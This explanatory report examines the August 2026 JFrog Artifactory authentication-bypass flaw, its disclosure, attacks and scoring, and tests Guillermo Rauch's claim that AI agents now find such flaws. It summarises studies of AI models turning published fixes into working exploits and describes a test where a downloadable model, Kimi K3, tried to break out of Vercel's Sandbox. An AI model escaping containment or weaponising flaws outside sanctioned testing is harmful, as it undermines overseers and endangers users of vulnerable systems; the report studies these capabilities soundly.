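# Guillermo Rauch's August 2026 post on the JFrog Artifactory flaw and AI agents

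## What Artifactory does and how software flaws are made public

Artifactory, made by the company JFrog, is server software that companies use to store and distribute the programs they build and the outside components those programs depend on. On 28 August 2026, JFrog disclosed a security flaw that let anyone who could reach a self-hosted Artifactory server over the network become its administrator. Two days later, Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, described the flaw on X as a sign that AI agents can now find such weaknesses. In the exchange that followed, Elon Musk forecast AI that is superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

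### From source code to customer

Suppose a company sells payroll software. Its developers write source code, the human-readable text of the program, and keep it in a system such as Git. A build server has to turn that text into a finished program before customers can run it. During the build, the server also brings in packages, which are ready-made components that other people wrote. According to JFrog's *What Is Artifactory?* (2026), the typical organisation brings in more than 450 new open-source packages a year. The build produces files that a computer can install or run, which developers call artifacts. An artifact repository is a server that stores and distributes them.

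Artifactory fetches packages from public collections and keeps copies, so the build server can get them from Artifactory instead of the open internet. After the build, it stores each version of the finished payroll program until another machine, usually a test machine, needs it. According to JetBrains' *What is an Artifact Repository?*, builds go from the repository to testing, then to staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), then to production, and most are never released. The released version goes to customers, and other teams in the company may also build it into their own programs. JFrog did not design Artifactory to hold the source code, which stays in Git.

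An administrator of this server controls what it holds and who may change it. An intruder with that control could replace the finished payroll program with a copy that has a hidden way in. The live system and the customers would then receive the altered copy, often automatically, because they accept whatever comes from the repository as genuine. If the intruder replaced an incoming package instead, the altered code would spread further, into every program the company later builds with that package. The developers could reread their own source code and find nothing wrong, because the change was not made there.

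John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, made a similar point to SC Media after the August disclosure, saying that an intruder with administrator rights can touch every build and package that an organisation ships to its customers. Watters sells security services, but the danger follows from a feature JFrog itself advertises, which is that everyone gets their files from a single place. Builders can partly defend against this by attaching a cryptographic signature to each file. A receiving machine that checks signatures will reject a swapped file, provided the signing keys are not on the compromised server. Without such checks, an intruder who controls the repository can control everything downstream. Noelle Murata of the security firm Xcape recommended signing and checking files in the same article.

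A program's software supply chain is the set of packages, build machines, repositories and suppliers behind it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which summarises the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that breaches through third parties in the supply chain rose 60% and now make up 48% of all breaches.

JFrog offers Artifactory in two forms. Cloud customers use servers that JFrog runs and updates. Self-hosted customers run the software on their own machines and must install every fix themselves. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*, JFrog had already secured its cloud servers against the August flaw, and cloud customers needed to do nothing. Self-hosted customers had to find the right fixed version and upgrade to it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026)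 lists six fixed versions for different release lines of the product.

### Authentication and how a flaw can bypass it

Authentication establishes who is connecting to a server, and authorisation establishes what that person may do there. IBM's *Authentication versus authorization* lists passwords and fingerprints under authentication, and permission to read, change or delete a file under authorisation. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication more strictly, requiring the person to prove that they possess and control something tied to the account, such as a password or a physical key.

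A hotel works in a similar way. The clerk checks a guest's passport and then issues a card that opens one room and the gym. A thief with a stolen passport may fool the clerk, just as an intruder with a stolen password may get into a computer system. An authentication bypass is like a mistake in the desk's procedure that lets a visitor get a card by only giving a name. If the name is the manager's, the card opens every door, even though the locks work correctly. Keeping the manager's passport in a safe doesn't help, because the clerk never asks for it. In the same way, a long password doesn't protect an administrator against a flaw that skips the password check.

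MITRE's *CWE-287*, an entry in a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure, describes products that do not adequately verify a claimed identity. JFrog classified the August flaw under this entry in the flaw's official record, *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026). The entry is abstract, and MITRE advises against using it to classify real flaws, so the label provides little information about what went wrong.

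Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as a way to break into systems. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, the first time flaws have led its count, while stolen credentials fell to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

### How a flaw becomes public

Researchers and software makers have a routine for this, which they call coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between the two sides, sets out the ideal sequence:

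1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker checks the report, confirms it and says when a fix will be ready. The finder agrees to publish nothing before that day, and may test the fix in the meantime.
3. On the agreed day the maker releases the fix, and both sides publish advisories, which are notices that describe the flaw and tell customers how to get the fix.
4. The flaw's entry appears in the public CVE list, usually soon afterwards.
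5. Customers install the fix.

CERT/CC calls this description very idealised. Some software makers never respond, and some people who find flaws then publish them on their own. Sometimes an advisory comes out before a fix exists.

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. As NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains, the CVE list dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with US government funding. MITRE and authorised organisations around the world, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. JFrog is one of these organisations and numbered its own flaw. It reserved CVE-2026-82329 on the afternoon of 28 August and published the record four hours later. JFrog may have learned of the flaw earlier, because a software maker can wait until a fix is ready before reserving a number. Many records also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 calculated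 from multiple-choice answers about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what it exposes. NIST may add a score where a record lacks one.

A CVE record can also leave out who found the flaw. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises software makers to consider crediting finders in their advisories and accepting anonymous reports. Crediting finders is therefore optional, and a reader of the public record may be unable to tell whether a person, a person with an AI tool, or an AI agent working largely alone found the flaw.

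### Why a fix also helps attackers

A skilled reader can work out what flaw a fix repaired by looking at what it changed in the software. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call the fix a "roadmap". Releasing a fix immediately leaves customers who have not yet installed it worse off, because their servers still have the flaw and more people can learn what it is.

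CISA's guidance argues against software makers fixing flaws without telling anyone, because customers are far less likely to install a fix when they don't know what it is for. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time is also risky, because attackers may discover it independently and a leak becomes more likely as more people know about it. Publishing the flaw seems better, but only for customers who act on the information quickly.

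Customers used to have some time to install a fix before attackers exploited a flaw. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 announced flaws. That margin has since shrunk, at least in some cases. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw's disclosure and then aimed it at government customers, though this is a single incident reported by one company. Customers have also become slower. According to Verizon figures cited by Axios, the median time companies took to fix critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Insurance Journal reports that only 26% of critical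 flaws were fully fixed, which Verizon attributes to there being too many to fix in the time available.

PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, agrees that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks, but thinks defenders still have the edge because the same tools help maintainers understand reports and write fixes faster. This argument is more persuasive for software that updates itself than for a self-hosted server, where a fix does nothing until the customer's staff install it.

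CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers already use, with deadlines by which federal agencies must fix them. Many companies also use it to decide which fixes to install first. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has warned that for widely used products facing the internet, the time defenders can safely wait for confirmed attacks is getting shorter.

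### What it means for an AI agent to find a flaw

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The model writes a command, a tool runs it, and the model receives the result as new text before writing the next command. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the tools were a command line and a text editor on a machine without internet access. Each Firefox run ended when the agent declared itself done or had used three million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. People had chosen the target, supplied the materials and set the token limit. In this field, "autonomous" generally means that nobody intervened during the run.

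In the sense that matters for Rauch's post, an agent finds a flaw when it identifies one that its operators did not know about and had not pointed it to. If the maker has no fix for it yet, the flaw is a zero-day. The agent has to search a large body of code without knowing whether it contains anything worth finding, and a false finding can look much like a real one. Someone, normally the maker, then has to confirm the result.

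Reproducing an announced flaw is a narrower job, because the agent already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. The result is also easier to check, since a correct answer affects the old version of the software but not the fixed one. To test this ability, Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes to a component of the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model in June 2026, reproduced 14 of the flaws and turned eight of them into working attacks, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, reproduced 11 and turned two into working attacks. The tests ran the component outside the full browser, so these attacks would not necessarily work on a user's machine.

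Using a flaw against a real organisation takes further work. The attacker must find servers that still lack the fix, deliver the attack and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues note that their tests covered none of this. However, the attacker does not need to discover the flaw, and can do great damage with one from a public advisory and an attack that someone else wrote.

A fast attack is therefore weak evidence about who or what found a flaw. SC Media reported that attackers were using the August flaw within days of JFrog's fix, but the advisory was already public by then, so they could have learned about the flaw from it.

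## The flaw disclosed on 28 August 2026 and the attacks that followed

JFrog's only public description of the flaw is one sentence in its advisory, which says that "an authentication weakness" may let "an unauthenticated attacker with network access" gain administrative privileges under the default configuration. "Unauthenticated" means that the attacker doesn't need an account on the server. "Network access" means only that the attacker's machine can send data to the server. Anyone can do that if the server is on the open internet, but if it is inside a company's network, an attacker would normally have to break into another machine there first.

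The flaw worked against servers in the default configuration, meaning that their owners had not changed the relevant settings. That is probably most servers, although JFrog gives no figure. JFrog recommended upgrading, but it also described a change of settings that lowers the risk for customers who could not upgrade quickly.

In its advisory, marked as last updated on 28 August, JFrog does not say who found the flaw or mention any attacks, so a customer who read only that page would not have learned that attackers were using it. JFrog also does not say when it secured its cloud servers or whether it had checked them for intruders.

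JFrog maintains several release lines of Artifactory at once, so a self-hosted customer can stay on a line such as 7.125 and receive small fixes without moving to a newer one. JFrog released a version that fixed the flaw for each of the six lines it supported at the time.

| Release line | Affected versions in the advisory | Fixed version | End of JFrog's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.161 | 7.161.0 to 7.161.19 | 7.161.20 | 27 January 2028 |
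| 7.146 | 7.146.0 to 7.146.36 | 7.146.38 | 16 October 2027 |
| 7.133 | 7.133.0 to 7.133.28 | 7.133.29 | 30 April 2027 |
| 7.125 | 7.125.0 to 7.125.19 | 7.125.20 | 30 April 2027 |
| 7.117 | 7.117.0 to 7.117.27 | 7.117.28 | 14 January 2027 |
| 7.111 | 7.111.4 up to 7.111.21 | 7.111.21 | 23 October 2026 |

On 25 August JFrog had told customers to install version 7.161.19 or 7.146.36 because of other flaws, but both versions still contained this one. Customers who upgraded promptly could wrongly believe their servers were safe, and they had to upgrade again three days later. In SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, Yasir Zahid of the security firm Secure.com advised customers to check their exact version number and not to rely on having updated in late August.

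### Customers on versions that JFrog no longer supports

The support dates in the table come from *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026), an article on a site that tracks when software makers stop maintaining their products. JFrog supports each self-hosted release line for 18 months after its first release. Support for the 7.104 line ended on 30 July 2026, four weeks before the disclosure. JFrog released no fix for 7.104 or older lines, and its policy means none will come.

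It is less clear whether those older versions have the flaw. JFrog's advisory starts at 7.111.4 and does not mention them, so Bissett declined to call them vulnerable, arguing that their owners had no way to find out from JFrog. But JFrog's CVE record for the flaw lists every version below 7.111.21 as affected. Government notices differ in the same way. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists all versions before 7.111.21, while the French government's response team, in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans JFrog Artifactory*, starts at 7.111.4.

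The CVE record may be right that old versions are affected, or JFrog may have left out a lower limit for convenience without testing them. The owner of an old server has to assume it is vulnerable, because an attacker could take it over if the owner wrongly assumes it is safe. In either case the remedy is to move to a supported line, which usually takes more planning than a small fix within the same line. Bissett quotes CISA's blunter instruction for such cases, from its KEV catalog, to "discontinue use if mitigations are unavailable."

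The oldest release line with a fix, 7.111, left support on 23 October. Anyone who upgraded to it from 7.104 in September would have needed another upgrade within two months to keep receiving fixes.

### How the severity score comes to 9.8

JFrog gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. The score is calculated from eight multiple-choice answers, which JFrog published in a short code called a vector. The table below lists the answers, one per row. Version 3.1 of the scoring system gives a fixed weight to seven of them, and the remaining one, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

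| Code | Question | JFrog's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV:N | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | No, complexity is low | 0.77 |
| PR:N | What rights must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Must another person do something, such as click a link? | No | 0.85 |
| S:U | Does the direct damage reach systems under separate control? | No, scope is unchanged | none |
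| C:H | How much secret information can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| I:H | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| A:H | How far can the attacker put the system out of service? | High | 0.56 |

The first four answers describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw. The formula multiplies their weights together, and then by a constant, to get the exploitability part:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

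The last three answers describe the damage. Here the formula takes what each kind of loss leaves intact (1 − 0.56 = 0.44), multiplies the three remainders, and subtracts the result from one:

1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 0.915

One "high" answer alone would give 0.56 and two would give about 0.81, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. Another constant turns this into the impact part:

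6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.87

The two parts add up to 9.76, and the rules require rounding up to the next tenth, which gives 9.8. The security company Intruder lists the same parts, rounded to 3.9 and 5.9, on its page about the flaw.

A second Artifactory flaw, from July, has the same vector as the August one except that the attacker needs an ordinary account first, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), an entry in the Croatian response team's database. That requirement lowers one weight from 0.85 to 0.62, the exploitability part of the score from 3.9 to 2.8, and the overall score to 8.8. On a server with thousands of users, it may not stop a determined attacker for long, but it shuts out a stranger who has only the server's address.

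With scope unchanged, 9.8 is the highest score the formula can produce. JFrog gave the worst available answer to each of the other seven questions. If it had also answered that the damage extends to systems under separate control, the score would have been 10. JFrog's answer on scope is defensible, since the flaw itself gives control only of the Artifactory system and reaching anything else takes further steps. But the score therefore understates what a break-in could lead to, because it leaves out harm further down the supply chain, the main worry about an artifact repository.

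The score also doesn't measure how many servers run the software, how many an outsider can reach, or whether anyone is attacking them, so a flaw in a program with ten users can score 9.8. A different Artifactory flaw that scored only 5.3 entered the KEV catalog on 27 August, the day before JFrog disclosed this one.

CISA added its own assessment to the CVE record on 2 September. It marked attacks as "active" and the control an attacker gains as "total", and said the attack can be automated. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. On 26 November 2026, its estimate for this flaw was 14.3%, higher than for 97% of all CVE entries, according to OffSeq, a service that tracks disclosed flaws. That 14.3% looks low for a flaw that attackers had already used widely, and confirmed attacks are a better guide for a customer deciding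 what to fix first.

### The first week

JFrog published the CVE record at 18:27 UTC on Friday 28 August, after the working week in Europe had ended. The best public count of attempts to use the flaw comes from Fastly, a company that delivers and filters web traffic for other companies. Fastly saw none that day, only single-digit numbers over the weekend, and about 75,000 on Monday 31 August. Security companies and researchers testing for the flaw sent roughly 73,000 of those, leaving about 2,000 from everyone else.

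The testers had largely stopped by Tuesday 1 September, but the count rose to about 171,000 that day and to about 406,000 on Wednesday. Fastly links the surge to the publication of a working attack on Tuesday.

These figures show how quickly interest spread, but they are weak evidence of how many break-ins took place. Fastly counted attempts across its own network, and one server can receive many of them. Attempts fail against machines that have the fix or do not run Artifactory. Fastly also sells a filter that blocks such attempts, so it has some interest in reporting large numbers, though it separated out the testers, which made Monday's figure far less alarming.

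watchTowr, another security company, looked at the attacks from closer up. It runs decoy servers, which appear to be real ones and record what intruders do. Early on Tuesday 1 September it reported that attackers were using the flaw against them. According to Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again*, watchTowr had so far seen only a small number of internet addresses behind the attacks and no large-scale scanning, but expected that to change. By Fastly's count it changed the same day.

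Two governments published notices on 1 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said that public reports indicated attacks, but did not claim to have seen any itself. France's CERT-FR covered the flaw in one notice with four others that JFrog had disclosed on 25 August. The notice did not mention attacks or give severity ratings, so administrators could not tell from it alone which of the five flaws to deal with first.

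A day later, on 2 September, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog and gave federal agencies until 5 September to fix it. Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which CISA (2025) cites in its notices of new entries, requires federal agencies to meet such deadlines but does not apply to private companies. Three days was short even by the catalog's standards, as agencies had been given two weeks to fix the Artifactory flaw listed on 27 August.

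A KEV listing is firmer evidence of attacks than a high CVSS score, because CISA adds flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2026). The entry does not include the attackers' identities, the number of victims or how CISA learned of the attacks. It was also not an early warning, since it appeared about two days after the attacks began.

### What the attackers did

On watchTowr's decoys, the intruders first gave themselves administrator credentials, then looked through the server's users and groups, stored credentials and links to other servers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical JFrog Artifactory Flaw to Mint Admin Tokens* (2026) also describes attackers listing users on servers in the default configuration. This is reconnaissance, which intruders do to learn what a system holds and what it connects to. It is not evidence that anyone had altered a package, and the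 decoys held no real packages to alter.

*Loud, Fast, and Everywhere*, a later short statement from the cloud security company Wiz, reports attacks that used this flaw and two older ones in Artifactory. Smith (2026) gives more of Wiz's findings in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, reporting that several groups were using the 28 August flaw independently. Smith also reports that some of the intruders Wiz investigated had run their own code on the servers and installed backdoors, hidden programs that let an attacker return later. Smith does not say which of the three flaws these intruders used, so some of the backdoors may have come from break-ins through the older two.

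Installing the fix does not remove backdoors or cancel stolen credentials. watchTowr therefore advised anyone who had run an affected version to assume that an intruder had been inside, review the server's records and replace its credentials. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that organisations should replace every administrator credential on every self-hosted server that had run an affected version. For a company with many servers, replacing the credentials is far more work than upgrading.

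None of these reports establishes whether people or AI agents carried out the attacks, and Techzine says this is unclear. The volume of attempts is not evidence of AI, because a simple script can send the same attack to thousands of servers.

### A confirmed victim

One organisation, OpenInfra Europe, has publicly confirmed a break-in through the flaw. It is the regional branch of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source data-centre software, including the widely used cloud platform OpenStack. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that attackers got into the organisation's self-hosted Artifactory server on 31 August and gained administrator rights.

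At the time of the break-in, the fix had been available for three days, two of them a weekend. watchTowr published its report the next day, CISA listed the flaw the day after that, and the federal deadline was still five days off. An organisation that waited for confirmed attacks before upgrading, as many do, would have been too late to prevent this break-in, even if it met CISA's deadline.

OpenInfra Europe did not notice the break-in for 15 days. On 15 September the server refused access to a legitimate user, which prompted an investigation. The organisation isolated the server and told anyone who had downloaded files from it between 28 August and 15 September to stop using them, remove them from their build systems and treat them as potentially compromised. That period starts on the day of disclosure, three days before the date the organisation gives for the break-in, presumably as a precaution.

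At the end of September, OpenInfra Europe had still not determined the full extent of the damage. Its warning does not prove that the attackers tampered with any package, but people who had downloaded from the server could not wait for proof and had to remove files that may have been sound. An intruder with administrator rights can force this cleanup on others without changing any files.

There are probably more victims, though the number is unknown. Several groups were attacking at once. Intruders who want to stay hidden avoid causing the kind of trouble that exposed this break-in, and a private company has less reason than an open-source foundation to post a notice on its homepage.

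### How quickly customers installed the fix

Wiz also found that 49% of the Artifactory servers it scanned were still vulnerable to the flaw two weeks after JFrog released the fix, according to Smith. The figure covers only the systems Wiz can see, and it does not distinguish servers on the open internet from those deep inside a company's network, which far fewer attackers could reach.

The pace of fixing was not slow by usual standards, although Wiz called it slow. Verizon found that the median time to fix a critical flaw in 2025 was 43 days, whereas about half of the Artifactory servers in Wiz's sample were safe after two weeks. The comparison is rough, since some of those servers may never have had the flaw and the two companies studied different organisations. Still, the customers as a group do not seem to have been unusually careless. The attackers needed three days, and very few organisations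 upgrade all their servers in that time.

The two older flaws that Wiz saw in use suggest that a critical rating does speed up patching. Although JFrog had fixed both earlier, 59% of the scanned servers still had one after six weeks, and 62% still had the other after about a month. CISA added both to the KEV catalog on 11 September. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Smith that companies still decide what to fix first based on whether a system faces the internet, and give less weight to how many other systems depend on it. An Artifactory server inside a company's network is therefore a low priority, even if every program the company ships passes through it.

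## What Rauch posted on 30 August 2026 and what it claimed

Guillermo Rauch posted about the flaw on Sunday 30 August, two days after JFrog's advisory and before the first public reports of attacks. Rauch is the cofounder and chief executive of Vercel, which Every's *Vercel’s Guillermo Rauch on What Comes After Coding* (2025) describes as a cloud platform for hosting and deploying web applications. Vercel runs its customers' website code and delivers the pages to visitors. It also develops Next.js, a free framework that many companies use to build their sites.

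### Vercel's AI products and its own security troubles

Much of what Vercel now sells is for AI agents or the people who build them. In a 2025 essay, Rauch called this the "AI Cloud" and matched each older kind of web service with a newer one. Vercel's AI SDK is a toolkit for programming agents, its AI Gateway passes requests to AI models, and its Sandbox runs code written by agents, isolated from other systems. The company also makes v0, an AI tool for building software, which had 3 million users by the time of Sequoia Capital's interview *Vercel CEO Guillermo Rauch*.

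Rauch therefore had a commercial interest in the subject of the post. People who think agents are very capable are more likely to build with them, and people who worry about what agents might do have a reason to pay for a sandbox. That interest is a reason to check what Rauch wrote against other evidence, but not to dismiss it.

Vercel's chief technology officer took a similar view that month in the company's *Everything hackable will get hacked*, arguing that AI models have become much better at security work over the past year. The CTO argued that defenders have a temporary lead because the best models will help them, while the models that attackers can freely download are somewhat weaker. The CTO had asked one of those downloadable models, Kimi K3, to break out of Vercel's Sandbox. It failed, though it tried several approaches on its own and built tools to test them.

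Rauch recommends deepsec, a free Vercel program that uses AI models to search a company's code for flaws, and says that Vercel gains nothing financially from its use. Users can choose where to buy access to the models, including from Vercel's AI Gateway, so the company has an indirect financial interest. Full reviews of Vercel's most important code cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Vercel had also been attacked in April that year, when intruders compromised Context.ai, an outside AI service that a Vercel engineer used, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Rauch said at the time that AI had "significantly accelerated" the intruders, citing their speed and their detailed knowledge of how Vercel works. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that no public evidence tied any specific model to the break-in.

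Speed and knowledge are indirect signs of AI, since a skilled team could show both, particularly if it had been inside for a while. One user reported that OpenAI warned of a stolen key on 10 April, more than a week before Rauch's statement, and that the key was used only at Vercel. If that is right, the intruders had more time to learn the system than the announcement suggested. Rauch may have had better evidence than the public because these were Vercel's own systems, but there is no sign that he had similar inside knowledge about Artifactory.

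On 25 August, the Next.js team released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a customer's server. Kalidindi (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-75604* that one affected only certain sites hosted on Windows machines. The other came from an outside image-decoding library that Next.js used through another package. Kalidindi found no confirmed attacks through either flaw as of 28 August. Vercel's customers were also dealing with urgent upgrades when Rauch wrote about JFrog's flaw that weekend.

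### The wording of the post and its reach

The security company Intruder reproduces the opening of the post on its page about the flaw. Rauch gives the CVE number and the score of 9.8, which he calls "disastrous" and compares to an earthquake of the same magnitude. He says that the flaw affects default configurations and that an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Intruder's copy breaks off partway through the next sentence, at "It's an RCE b". RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own programs on someone else's machine over a network.

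The point about AI agents comes from second-hand summaries that paraphrase Rauch's post. Press coverage of the exchange adds little because it concentrated on Musk. The Free Press Journal, for example, describes Musk's reply in detail but doesn't quote Rauch. Rauch may have said that an AI found this flaw, or only that AI agents can now find flaws like it, which would need different evidence.

By about 31 August, X had displayed the post 344,718 times, including repeat displays to the same person. Users had liked it 2,488 times, bookmarked it 965 times, reposted it 185 times and replied 113 times. Intruder gave the flaw 62 out of 100 for social media attention, relative to other flaws that had trended in the previous 12 months.

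The post may have done some good, whatever the merits of its argument. JFrog had published its advisory on Friday evening, European time, and some administrators may have first heard of the flaw from Rauch on Sunday. There are no figures on how many upgraded because of his post.

### The earthquake comparison

Seismologists measure earthquakes on a logarithmic scale. Each whole step up means ten times as much movement on a seismograph and about 32 times as much energy. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. A magnitude 9.8 earthquake would release about 2.8 times as much energy as the Chilean one.

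A one-point difference in CVSS scores has no fixed meaning, unlike on the seismic scale, where it means 32 times the energy. JFrog's July flaw scored 8.8, one point lower, only because its attacker needs an ordinary account. Removing that requirement makes the exploitability part of the CVSS formula about 1.4 times as large.

A 9.8 is also a common score for a critical flaw, since every flaw with the same eight answers receives it, but nobody has ever recorded an earthquake that strong. A CVSS score describes what an attacker could do, not something that has already happened, as an earthquake's magnitude does. On the day Rauch posted, Fastly was seeing only single-digit numbers of attempts to exploit the flaw. The comparison does convey that 9.8 is near the top of the scale and that customers should hurry, which is probably all Rauch intended.

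### Whether the flaw is remote code execution

Most of the opening of Rauch's post matches JFrog's advisory and its scoring of the flaw, but it leaves out that an attacker must be able to reach the server and that JFrog had already secured its cloud servers. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that most organisations with mature security should already keep Artifactory off public networks.

The term "RCE" (remote code execution) fits the advisory less well. JFrog says an attacker may obtain administrative privileges, which means control of the Artifactory software. Remote code execution would mean control over what the underlying machine runs. JFrog did not use the term for the 28 August flaw, although its list of past flaws includes one from 2022 and another from 2024 that it says could lead to remote code execution. The advisories for both Next.js flaws also use the term.

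Still, Rauch was close to right. An Artifactory administrator can replace a package with altered code that other machines will then run, which achieves the same result more slowly. Wiz later found intruders running their own programs on some Artifactory servers, although they may have used other flaws to do so. Rauch may also have qualified the term in the words that followed. "A flaw that can lead to remote code execution" would be a fair description, and the difference hardly mattered to a customer deciding whether to upgrade that weekend.

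### Who found the flaw

A reader of the post could come away with any of four beliefs about AI and this flaw:

1. An AI found it.
2. An AI could have found it.
3. An AI can turn JFrog's published fix into a working attack.
4. The attackers used AI.

JFrog has not said who found the flaw. Its advisory still named no finder in late November, three months after the disclosure, and JFrog's official CVE record has no credit, although the format allows one. The Stack reported in early September that it was unclear how the flaw came to light, and that OpenAI, whose models had found other Artifactory flaws in July, did not mention this one in its technical write-up.

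Little can be inferred from JFrog not crediting a finder for this flaw, because its advisory page does not credit finders for the neighbouring August flaws either. The security firm NetSPI found two of the flaws that JFrog disclosed on 12 August, one of them also an authentication bypass. JFrog lists both without mentioning NetSPI, whose role is known because it published its own account.

OpenAI's silence is slightly stronger evidence that it didn't find the flaw, since it had already published several such finds and had little reason to hide another. But if OpenAI had reported the flaw and was still waiting for the fix, coordinated disclosure would have required it to say nothing yet. JFrog's own staff may also have found the flaw, since they had good reason to reread their code after July and could have done so with or without AI tools.

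Readers could easily have assumed that OpenAI's models found this flaw, because it became public within weeks of the flaws they did find. On 31 August, the day after Rauch's post, the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, linked Musk's warning to nine Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's models had found. The entry does not mention the 28 August flaw. Two days later, *Elon Musk advirtió que la IA hackeará mejor que cualquier experto humano* (2026), from the Argentine news site iProUP, presented the new flaw and OpenAI's discoveries side by side as the background to Musk's forecast, though it described them as two separate cases.

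Even a credit might not settle the matter. Kalidindi credits "evolutionstorm and B0RI" with finding the Windows flaw in Next.js, but that credit doesn't show whether they used an AI agent or how much of the work it did.

### Whether an AI could have found it

This is a claim about what AI can do, and it could be true even if a person found the flaw. The main evidence for it is that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in the same product a few weeks earlier. JFrog confirmed this and said it had worked with OpenAI to fix them. Models that can find several flaws in a program can plausibly find another, but this one may have been harder to find.

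Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a version of Artifactory from before 28 August, with no hint of where to look, and seeing whether it reports the flaw. They would have to use a model whose training data ends before the disclosure, because a newer one may have been trained on the advisory. They would also need to count false reports, because an agent that lists a thousand possible flaws is not much help even if the real one is among them. False reports are evidently a practical problem, since Vercel's technology officer advises deepsec users to review every finding themselves.

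### Whether AI had a part in the attacks

There is good general evidence that AI can turn a published fix into an attack. Xiao and colleagues showed it for a component of Firefox. Open-source projects develop in public, so clues about a flaw can appear before the official announcement. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that agents can turn these clues into working attacks, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). This weakens the agreement to keep a flaw secret until its fix is ready, and Madhavapeddy wants projects to release fixes faster.

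Someone published a working attack on the Artifactory flaw within four days of the fix. The Stack's report does not say whether that person used AI. The case is also a poor test of what AI adds, because JFrog rated the attack's complexity as low and The Stack called it trivial. A competent person could probably have worked it out from the fix in that time without AI.

No public evidence shows whether the attackers used AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reported on 1 September that attacks had begun days after the disclosure, so Rauch probably did not have them in mind when he posted on 30 August. CISA notes in the CVE record that attacks can be automated, but this means only that an attacker can script them, which doesn't require AI.

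### How far Rauch's inference goes

Rauch may have meant only that flaws of this kind are now within reach of AI agents, and that the Artifactory flaw is a sign of this. There is a good case for this more modest claim, based partly on evidence that appeared after the post.

The age of the flaw is part of the case. JFrog says it affects version 7.111.4, from a release line that dates from April 2025, so it went undisclosed for at least 16 months or so. It then came to light within weeks of OpenAI's models finding other flaws in the same program. JFrog's list of advisories has nine entries for January 2024 to 26 July 2026, and 43 for the 33 days after that.

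The same thing was happening across the industry. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that since April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. On the crude assumption that people found as many flaws in 2026 as the year before and AI found the rest, AI would have found more than half of the 2026 flaws. Its share of the flaws on JFrog's list that summer would be higher still.

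That assumption is generous to Rauch. News of OpenAI's finds probably drew human researchers to Artifactory and prompted JFrog to search its own code. Some of the July entries also concern flaws that newer versions of Artifactory no longer had, so part of the jump may come from JFrog recording older flaws late. Even a fair estimate of the odds wouldn't show who found this particular flaw.

People were finding such flaws before AI agents could. JFrog's list has an entry from early 2023 for another authentication bypass in Artifactory, which let an attacker without an account gain extra rights. A flaw like the 2026 one would therefore be expected now and then even if AI agents had not improved. It would count as evidence for Rauch's claim only if its finder were known and explained what the agent did, how much a person guided it and how many false leads it produced.

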